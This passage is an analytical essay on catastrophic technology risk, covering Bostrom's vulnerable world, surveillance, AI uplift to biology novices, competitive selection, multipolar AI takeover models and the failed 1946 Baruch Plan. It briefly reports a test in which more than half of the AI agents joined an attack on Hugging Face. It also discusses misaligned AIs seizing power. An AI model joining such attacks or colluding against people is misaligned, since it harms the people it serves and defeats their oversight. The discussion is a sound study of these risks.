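### What the formula leaves out

The number p combines the chance that someone tries with the chance that the attempt works. A p of one in a million could mean that one person in 10,000 tries each year and one attempt in 100 succeeds. In that case, most attempts would fail, and the police would have a chance to catch the people behind them before they tried again.

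The formula also treats the actors' decisions as unrelated, although wars, ideologies and earlier attacks influence many people at once. Suppose that nobody attacks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth each of a million actors has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each actor's average chance is still one in a million a year, and the yearly chance of at least one disaster falls from 63 to 10 per cent, but the bad year would see around ten disasters. If each destroyed one city, ten at once might be harder to survive than one a year. The long gaps would, however, give people valuable time to prepare if a single disaster could kill billions.

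Defence lowers p for every actor at once. If it stopped 99.99 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a million actors would be no more dangerous than a hundred facing no defence.

Finally, p is unlikely to stay the same after an attack. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Controls on access to such germs became stricter afterwards, and American laboratories that handle them now have to assess whether their staff are suitable. A society can learn from small incidents if they come before large ones, but with a contagious disease, the first successful attack could also be the worst.

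### Private weapons from nanofactories

80,000 Hours warns that widespread access to atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could let many people independently make things as destructive as nuclear weapons or catastrophic pandemics. This would be the easy-nukes problem with a very large number of actors. If a billion households had the means, and each had a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 63 per cent.

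The warning applies to unrestricted machines, but restrictions might not hold for long. Once one owner had bypassed the restrictions and shared copies of the unrestricted machine, the number of dangerous actors might rise from almost none to millions within weeks.

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would rearrange atoms but couldn't turn one element into another, so a household could not use it to make plutonium from air and soil. The greater worry is a weapon that needs no rare material. 80,000 Hours doesn't show that anyone could build one, and it points out that APM might also improve medicine enough to make pandemics less dangerous. The danger from private weapons is plausible, but APM may never be developed.

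### How much has AI helped novices?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory side of making a virus.

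The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On the task of growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people completed each step with AI than without it, except for one step. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

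The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had designed it for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate is more informative, because it indicates that a tenfold effect on a typical task is unlikely.

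The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. It may also understate what AI can do, since participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But more practice with the models might not have helped much, as the heaviest users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

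The models are also out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its finding concerns people with money and staff, not beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest the two groups might differ because novices, unlike experts, often can't recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

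In the formula, 10,000 actors pose a yearly risk of 1 per cent. Multiplying each actor's chance of success by 1.4 would raise that risk to 1.4 per cent. An AI that let ten times as many people make a serious attempt would instead raise it to almost 10 per cent. The trial provides little evidence about whether AI would let more people make an attempt, because everyone in it already had a laboratory.

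### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects halting all technological development as unrealistic and catastrophic in itself, though he favours delaying particularly dangerous inventions. He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much against small groups. Halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one willing user or thousands. If the possible numbers span a factor of between a thousand and a million, halving the number of willing people covers only a small part of that range.

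This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means stopping people before they act, almost without fail. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and when it finds something suspicious, a human officer looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

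Policing within states would not be enough. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Domestic police also can't stop their own government from launching a first strike. Bostrom therefore wants a global authority that can make every state police such weapons and can prevent war between the great powers. He accepts that a dominant superpower could do this as well as an international institution could.

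He also thinks it might be too late to start building a surveillance system once the danger is obvious. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and someone could explain how to misuse it the next. Governments might therefore have to build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off.

### Would surveillance create the tyranny it is meant to avert?

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) see Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritically embracing security thinking can lead. A government that could stop every bomber could also stop every protest organiser, at almost no extra cost. Bostrom calls a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism" because it would give a future ruler most of what a tyranny needs.

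False accusations would be a serious problem even under honest rulers. If one person in a million is planning mass murder, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 plotters. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag eight million, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even that would require a system that wrongly flagged no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

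In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that surveillance could also produce more attackers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If totalitarian rule turns some of its victims against humanity, then more surveillance could create more people willing to destroy everything, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. He would rather resist totalitarian movements and draw people away from extremism.

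His evidence for this spiral is thin, resting mainly on a novel and older writing about totalitarianism. In that novel, an American billionaire joins the plot because of his ecological beliefs. Bostrom's estimate about motives also weakens the objection. If halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling it would increase it only slightly, and a system that stopped nearly all of them would still be worth having on that count.

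The danger of abuse is harder to answer. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, and letting each see only the information it needed. This would protect people only while those bodies stayed independent. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much harsher one built in panic after an attack. This is his best reply and a good reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't show that governments should put a camera on everyone before anyone has found a weapon that would justify it. Although Ćirković criticizes Bostrom, he defends him on this point, because Bostrom's case for harsh measures gets stronger only as the threat grows.

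### Could defence and resilience be enough?

Nielsen proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis" as a rough opposite of Bostrom's. The hypothesis is that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He doesn't claim to know which is true, and sees them as two ends of a scale.

Nielsen points out that the danger of a technology depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a germ causes a pandemic, for example, depends partly on people's immunity. Vaccines and clean air can therefore make a society less vulnerable without surveillance. Sotos likewise concludes that defences must advance alongside new treatments. Companies won't supply enough protection by themselves, because people who don't pay for it benefit too. Nielsen therefore suggests taxing harmful technologies, as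 governments tax pollution.

Bostrom agrees that protective technology should come first where possible, but he doubts it can deal with every danger. Some weapons might keep their advantage over defences however far technology advances, and there may never be an affordable way to protect a city from a nuclear explosion inside it. Defence would then depend on policing to find the bomb or the bomber first.

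People also might not spot the danger in time. Nielsen imagines a planet whose sand consists of magnesium grains and whose air is carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and they would have to learn a good deal of chemistry before discovering that a spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight. By then, anyone who understood the chemistry could do it. Ćirković's other proposal, a map of possible technologies showing where the black balls are, has a similar problem. Governments could use the map to avoid them, but attackers could also use it to find them.

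### Watching materials instead of people

For many weapons, controlling a few essential materials or machines may be enough. Bostrom suggests that governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it. He also recommends licences, background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key equipment. These measures reduce the number of capable actors without requiring cameras in anyone's home. In the earlier table, reducing the number from a million to 10,000 cuts the yearly risk from 63 to 1 per cent. Controls on nuclear material seem to have worked this way, since no private group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

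The approach fails if the ingredients are as easy to get as glass and batteries. It can also fail if one country is careless, because attackers can go wherever the rules are weakest. Bostrom notes that existing controls on biology focus on samples of dangerous organisms, while information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

With APM, governments would need to watch only those who designed and altered nanofactories, as long as every machine kept its restrictions. Once copies of an unrestricted machine had spread, they would have to watch anyone who might own one. Controlling materials is a good substitute for surveillance now, but it might therefore stop working suddenly.

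### Enforcement short of world government

If Bostrom is right that we may invent a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, the world needs a reliable way to stop certain acts. He says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. A mixed order, with a central body for those few dangers rather than one government for everything, would be enough.

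States may also find it easier to cooperate against small groups than to limit their own weapons. No government wants private citizens to be able to destroy its cities, so the great powers could each police their own territory and jointly pressure any weaker country that refused to do the same. The order would then remain multipolar. This would be harder if a great power wouldn't or couldn't police its own territory. The others would have to live with the risk, go to war, or rely on an existing authority strong enough to compel it. Such an authority would be a thin singleton.

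Even a desperate need for such an authority wouldn't guarantee that anyone would create it. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew they could be destroyed at any time. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A weapon that anyone could make would frighten governments more, but they might have only days to respond, and they can take decades to negotiate a treaty. Wide access to such a weapon could therefore end in catastrophe before it led to any common authority.

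## Where would long competition among many lead?

Suppose the world avoids that catastrophe, no war ends the competition, and no power gets far enough ahead to dictate to the rest. Many states, firms and perhaps AI systems then compete for generations, all with the same cheap production. They might continue indefinitely, or merge into a few large powers or a single one. They might also change so much to keep up that nothing they once cared about survives.

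### The price of spending a tenth

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argued that unchecked competition could eliminate everything people value and still produce plenty of intelligence and complexity. Evolution favours the traits that produce the most descendants, and those need not include joy, friendship or even consciousness. Humour, music and play may have lasted because they helped our ancestors impress mates and allies. Minds that run as software might find more efficient ways to show their abilities.

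Bostrom described two possible outcomes of long competition. Minds that want only to work might outbreed all others. Or minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until the economy was busy and technically brilliant but nobody in it experienced anything.

A small example shows how the selection works. Two groups start with equal wealth, and each grows in proportion to the income it reinvests. The savers reinvest everything. The spenders use 10 per cent of their income for music, holidays and looking after the old, so they grow at nine-tenths of the savers' rate. When the savers have doubled their wealth n times, the spenders' share of the total is

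share = 1/(1 + 2^(0.1n))

| Times the savers have doubled | Spenders' share | Time taken if doubling takes 30 years | Time taken if doubling takes a month |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | – | – |
| 10 | 33% | 300 years | 10 months |
| 50 | 3% | 1,500 years | 4 years |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 years | 8 years |

At the pace of economic growth in recent history, a taste for music reduces a group's influence very little over any period a government might plan for. If economies doubled every month, the group would lose most of its influence within a few years because of that taste.

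But the spenders' wealth keeps growing even as their share of the total falls. Growth has to stop somewhere, and about 44 doublings would raise the world's present energy use to the entire output of the Sun. The spenders would then have about 4 per cent of that output, which is hundreds of billions of times as much energy as humanity uses now. They could live very well on it for as long as the savers left them alone. The arithmetic of growth is therefore not enough to establish Bostrom's conclusion, which also requires the savers to take what the spenders have or price them out of something they can't live without.

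The example also assumes that the tenth produces nothing useful. Some apparent indulgence may yield at least as much as it uses, because rested people make fewer mistakes and curious people find things nobody asked them to look for.

### Wages when workers can be copied

The chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on worlds with many competing powers describes one way people could be priced out. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until most people have only just enough to live on. Rich countries escaped this because their output grew faster than their population. Software workers could bring the problem back, because making a new one takes minutes instead of the twenty years it takes to raise a human worker.

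Suppose a copy of an AI worker earns $20 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Every owner profits by making more copies until wages fall or hardware prices rise enough to close the gap. People who live on wages then have to compete with AI workers that can be hired for the price of their electricity. Bostrom compares these people to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about two million by the early 1950s.

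Unlike horses, many people own land, shares or a pension. If machines did all the work, total income would be far larger, and nearly all of it would go to the owners of capital. Someone with modest savings could become rich, while someone with none would depend on relatives, charity or the state. People as a whole would be in the most danger if they lost control of the capital, or if the number of people sharing it could grow as fast as the number of machines.

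### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what selection would do to a civilisation spreading between the stars. He assumed that colonists want different things, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that selection has had plenty of time to work. He also assumed that nobody enforces claims to empty places, so whoever lands first gets them. Such claims would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light.

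A colony in the model lands at a star, grows for a while until it has resources R, and then launches ships that each cost C. If A ships must set out for one to survive, the average colony founds

G = R/(C × A)

new colonies. Suppose G is 2 at the frontier. A colony could then leave somewhat earlier with fewer resources, or send its ships further and lose more of them, and still replace itself. Colonies that did this would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. The same thing would happen again until G had fallen to 1. At the very edge, therefore, a colony's whole growth goes into ships, of which on average one succeeds. If it launches a million, 999,999 fail.

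Frontier colonists would also accept far fewer ships to make each one tougher. If the danger is the same at every point of the journey, a trillion ordinary ships are worth a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that support only slow growth, such as most starlight. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values rush to catch up instead of settling down. So the model predicts a lot of waste at the frontier and a lot of unused matter behind it, which slower settlers with other values might use. Hanson acknowledges that he barely considered these later settlers, or whether colonies might agree on property rights.

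Selection is stronger when it acts over more generations. According to *Space races*, Hanson's settlers travel short distances and so go through many generations, whereas settlers who travelled very long distances would go through few. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race eventually ends.

A patient group could also avoid the waste. If it wanted to fill the universe with happy lives, it could expand as fast as its most ruthless competitor and create those lives only when nothing was left to claim. Until then, its ships would only have to carry the instructions for creating them. If the weight of the instructions slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, the ships would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years. Software can check its copies for errors, so the instructions might survive the journey.

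That requires extraordinary self-control from every colony along the way, and each would have to be able to defend its claims after it stopped racing. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Patience is also less attractive in the example of savers and spenders, because the spenders could match the savers by giving up music for a thousand years, but the people alive during those years would hear none.

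### Why competitors might merge

Competition can also reduce the number of competitors. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, software copies of human brains accurate enough to do the same work. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group.

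A superorganism could save a worker when it was most alert, run a copy for an hour, then delete it and start a fresh one. It could also train thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the best. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would resist both practices. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. A country that banned them would fall behind, and if economies doubled every few weeks, it would have little time to reverse the ban.

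Superorganisms would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own members. Such losses would horrify people, but a superorganism would see them as ordinary deletion because it could replace the lost members by copying the survivors onto captured hardware.

Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations for decades, was unconvinced by Shulman's argument. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty at small scales but much less at large ones. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind. A single version that does every job fairly well could lose to specialists. Contracts might also provide most of the benefit without shared values, because an emulation could agree before being copied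 that the copy would stop running once it no longer earned enough to cover its costs. Hanson thought Shulman had shown at most that organisations would be somewhat larger than today's.

The cryptographer Wei Dai gave a version of the argument that doesn't need emulations. Companies often gain by growing, but their staff have their own aims, so managers spend more and more effort on supervision and office politics, until growing further no longer helps. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that a company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to the chief executive, would avoid most of these problems. At the extreme, the most efficient economy might be one run entirely by copies of a single AI. A country could nationalise everything, put one AI in charge and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

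How far this goes depends on what costs remain. Suppose each worker adds $100 a day to a company's income, and coordinating each pair of workers costs one cent a day. With n workers there are about n²/2 pairs, so one more worker adds $100 and costs about n cents. The company therefore stops growing at about 10,000 workers. If AI removed 99 per cent of the cost per pair, it would stop at about a million, which is enormous for a company but still far from a whole economy.

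In the discussion under Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that the remaining difficulty might be getting even perfectly loyal staff to understand a large and complicated plan. Dai replied that the divisions of a company could run almost independently and still charge each other efficient prices. He also thought AI copies could specialise without losing their common aims, which would answer Hanson's point about emulations.

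Shah also raises political objections. Laws already stop many companies from merging, and a country with an inefficient economy doesn't disappear. Dai accepts that some countries would resist centralisation, but expects them to lose influence over time. He points out that many Western intellectuals once favoured central planning because they thought the Soviet economy would win, and he admits that this is also a warning about predicting the future from theory.

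Dai's argument explains why each competitor might become more unified, but not why only one would remain. Several countries with similar AI would remain separate if they all reorganised in the same way. His mechanism needs a large gap in ability to produce a singleton, and wide access to the technology makes such a gap less likely. His mechanism does make a few centralised blocs more likely than many small independent actors. In *AGIs as collectives*, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that even a developer who trained only one AI would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share knowledge. Counting AI systems may therefore exaggerate how many independent powers there are.

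### Losing influence with nobody to blame

People might lose their influence even if no AI or government ever tried to take it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch told stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whoever carries out its parts. An arms race is an example, because a general who refuses to take part loses his post and his replacement continues the race.

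In Critch's main story, companies automate their managers as well as their workers, because those that do so grow faster. They trade mostly with one another and eventually form a "production web" that could run without people. Its activities use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time everyone sees the danger, the companies are too well defended and too deeply involved in daily life for anyone to stop them.

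Shareholders seem to have little reason to let their companies make the air unbreathable. If a company's AI does what its owners want, the company can be fully automated, as efficient as any other, and still pay its profits to those owners. Competition forces it to produce cheaply but doesn't determine how the owners use the profits. This outcome would therefore require either AI systems with aims of their own or an ordinary pollution problem, in which each company gains by fouling air that everyone shares. Governments know how to deal with pollution, so the outcome depends largely on whether people still control their governments.

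Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures might stop serving people if they no longer needed human work. These systems have served people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems couldn't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep enough of them willing. If AI did all that work, a government could ignore its citizens with little harm to itself. A loss of influence in one place would also spread to others, since companies that no longer needed workers could pay for lobbying and for the films and news that shape opinion.

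States that live on oil give some idea of how governments would act if they didn't need their people's taxes or labour. Many of them tax their people lightly and take little notice of what they want. Norway is the obvious exception. It had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the money. That suggests people can keep power over a government that doesn't need their taxes, if they have strong institutions before the new income arrives. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and its army, so even this example doesn't test the case that worries Kulveit and his co-authors.

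AI could also help people keep control. Someone with a loyal AI adviser could read every bill before a parliament and notice when a pension fund voted against its members' interests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each person, company and country would still feel pressure to let AI decide a little more, since those that insisted on human judgement would be slower, but they don't prove that such help would fail.

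### The case for many powers

Defenders of competition think that a world with many powers could be both safer and freer, and that pessimists underrate how much rivals can gain from each other.

Eric Drexler, whose work on nanofactories began this debate, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One system might propose designs for a bridge, a second test them and a third look for faults, while people chose between the results. Together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, but none of them would need its own plans for the world. Dai objects that services with different aims would interfere with each other, so a unified AI would improve itself faster. Shah thinks services would be easier to build. If both are right, services might come first and then face pressure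 to consolidate.

Drexler also argued that abundance changes what is worth fighting over. Suppose two powers each own half of everything, and each doubling of its wealth makes a power better off by the same amount. New technology will double total wealth d times. If they share the gains equally, each gets d doublings. If one seizes everything, it gets d + 1. Suppose a failed attempt leaves it no better or worse off than it is today. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above

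p = d/(d + 1)

With no growth ahead, the attempt is worth making at any chance of success. With one doubling ahead, it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. That threshold rises to 91 per cent with ten doublings, which would make the world about a thousand times as rich, and to 95 per cent with twenty.

This is a good reason to expect rich rivals to be cautious, but it depends on what they want. A power that wanted as many stars as it could get would value the second half of the universe as much as the first, so about an even chance of winning everything would be enough to tempt it. The calculation also assumes that each side will honour the bargain later, which is hard to promise when power shifts rapidly.

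In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, describe how such bargains might hold without a ruler. They see civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made of people and institutions that cooperate because each expects to benefit. They want to extend this cooperation to AI through secure computers, cryptography and contracts enforced by software. Participants would need to agree only on rules for trading and refusing to trade, not on what is good.

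Their approach suits exchanges that computers can observe from start to finish. A program can release a payment when a file arrives, but it can't stop an army from taking a mine. The approach also helps only those who have something to offer, so people whose labour is worth nothing would need to start with property or political rights. Still, better contracts would let independent powers capture many of the gains from cooperation that Dai expects only a single owner to achieve.

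### Are several AIs safer than one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend a world of many AIs for another reason. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning its values fit humanity's. If one AI takes over, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large number share power, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this minority could protect people by joining coalitions, as small states do. They admit that humanity could instead die as a bystander in wars between AIs, and their preference for many AIs is tentative.

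Their example relies on the law of large numbers, so it assumes that each AI is a separate draw. If all the AIs are copies of one system, they are either all aligned or all misaligned. With eleven AIs, the chances are as follows.

| | Eleven independent AIs | Eleven copies of one AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one is aligned | 69% | 10% |
| Most are aligned | 0.03% | 10% |

Independent failures among the AIs help a great deal if a few friendly AIs are enough, but make things much worse if a majority must be friendly. The argument for several AIs therefore requires both that their failures are independent and that a minority can protect people from the rest. A minority has the best chance where defence takes few resources and the hostile AIs distrust one another.

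The evidence suggests that today's systems are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Developers train on much of the same text, and some train their models on answers from a competitor's model.

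Nobody knows whether misalignment, such as hostile aims, would follow the same pattern as wrong answers in a test. The break-in at Hugging Face is a closer example of the danger. More than half of the agents in that test, but not all, joined the attack, so their common origin didn't make them all behave alike. However, the agents that stayed out didn't prevent the attack.

Shared faults can also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute warns that similar AI agents checking one another's work can all make the same mistake with high confidence, which looks like agreement to a supervisor. For safety, the number of separate developers probably matters more than the number of systems. If a thousand AIs came from five developers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one family was aligned would be 41 per cent. If all thousand systems were independent, it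 would be almost certain that at least one was aligned.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether several AIs would survive long enough to balance one another. In their model the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second survives only if it has finished its defences by then. The first one wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three, a follower 60 days behind has no chance of surviving. If an attack takes 30 days, a follower that is 15 days behind and needs five days to prepare a defence will survive. The speed at which the AIs develop does not affect the outcome, provided it is the same for both. With a half-year lag, like the one between closed and open models, a follower could survive only if an attack took more than six months to prepare.

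The model is harsh because it allows no bargaining and treats any attack on an unprepared rival as a complete success. It also assumes an AI whose goal is to disable every rival, which might not be true of Drexler's services. But it shows that publishing an AI model after six months may create many users without creating any rivals to the leader.

### How fast, and under what law

Whether a plural order destroys what its members value depends heavily on whether property rights survive large differences in power. History has examples of each outcome. European settlers in North America signed treaties with the people who lived there and broke them when they wanted the land. Luxembourg and Singapore are rich and tiny, and their neighbours have left them alone for decades. They have benefited from the norm against conquest, but that norm is untested in a world where the strong are a million times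 as rich as the weak.

A levy on wealth could also protect the spenders, if someone could collect it. Suppose the savers' wealth grows at 5 per cent a year and the spenders' at 4.5 per cent, and both groups pay half a per cent of their wealth each year into a fund that is divided equally between them. If each group reinvests what it receives, the spenders' share falls at first but settles at 29 per cent. A flat tax on reinvested income would only delay the spenders' losses, because it would slow both groups' growth in the same proportion and the spenders would lose just as much ground with each doubling. Limits on copying AI workers could similarly keep wages above the cost of electricity.

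Bostrom thought that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy of this kind could prevent the worst outcomes, by changing which behaviour competition rewards. It would have to apply to everyone, because whoever stayed outside would gain most from everybody else's restraint. Suppose everyone agreed to spend a tenth of their income on things other than growth, except one holdout with 1 per cent of the world's wealth. The holdout would own half of everything after about 66 doublings, if growth could continue for that long. The others would have about 2,000 years to respond if each doubling took 30 years, but only five and a half years if each took a month, and by then the holdout might be too strong to tax.

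## Could a single world order form by agreement?

Enforcing a levy on every holdout requires an authority that even the strongest powers obey. One power could impose such an authority by conquest, or all the powers could agree to create one. They probably came closest to agreeing in 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand its bombs and the industry behind them to an international agency if every other country accepted the same controls. The talks deadlocked within months, largely for reasons that would also apply to AI or nanofactories.

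### An agency that owned the uranium

Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American offer. He asked a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, to design the controls. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the group's leading scientist. Their plan appeared in March 1946 in the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

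The consultants rejected the obvious approach, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, gives their reasons. Power stations and bombs need the same mines, refineries and reactors, so inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions at every stage. The job would take huge numbers of experts, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers policing others. The consultants also expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would.

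The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every reactor that could make bomb material. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which experts then wrongly believed nobody could use for weapons. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions, because mining its own uranium would itself break the rules. Since mining is an early step in making a bomb, other countries would also have time to react.

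Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe a further safeguard in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the Authority collapsed, no single country would end up with all of them.

The consultants planned no international stock of bombs for punishing cheats. They estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to matter. In that time, the other members could go to war with ordinary weapons and bomb the plant. Lilienthal admitted that his plan was only a warning device. The Authority by itself would therefore not have been a singleton. It would have owned the world's most dangerous industry but could not have defended it against a great power unless the other members were willing to fight.

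### Why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American offer to the United Nations in June 1946, thought a warning was not enough. He estimated the warning time at three months to a year and wanted guaranteed punishment, possibly including atomic attack. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
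|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the dangerous industry | The Authority, including all mines | The Authority, but private companies could mine and refine | Each country |
| First step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| End of the American bombs | At a later stage, with no date | Once the controls worked | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
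| Response to a breach | Left open, though the consultants expected war | Swift punishment that no country could veto | Penalties under each country's own law, with the veto intact |

In December 1946, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated the plan. The talks continued until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

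Neither side could solve the problem of which steps should come first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with two things the Americans didn't know: how far its research had got and how much uranium it had. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to reveal both at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the Americans, who would have had to disarm before any inspectors were at work. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm.

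Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which was probably the least important issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, regardless of the Security Council's rules. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control agency make some inspection decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the American side may have missed a chance to bargain by insisting on its original position.

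Inspection was a deeper obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb and how weak the Soviet Union was after the war. Gromyko was willing to accept periodic visits to declared sites, but his proposals did almost nothing to address secret ones.

Both governments also expected to do well without an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up. Two of the government's scientific advisers said three or four years, and it took four. Stalin had committed to building a bomb soon after the attack on Hiroshima. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

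Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better diplomacy wouldn't have saved it. They also suggest that two equally strong powers might have found it easier to agree, since each could have given up the same thing at the same time. This is a point in favour of wide access, because nobody has to surrender a monopoly when several powers have the same technology, although there are more governments to persuade and watch.

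The world instead got the International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker body that has inspected countries' nuclear industries since 1957 but does not own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on the lessons for AI, suggests that limited enforcement aimed at particular dangers may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The small number of nuclear states supports this, but those limited controls left the strongest powers with their weapons.

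### Is a world state inevitable anyway?

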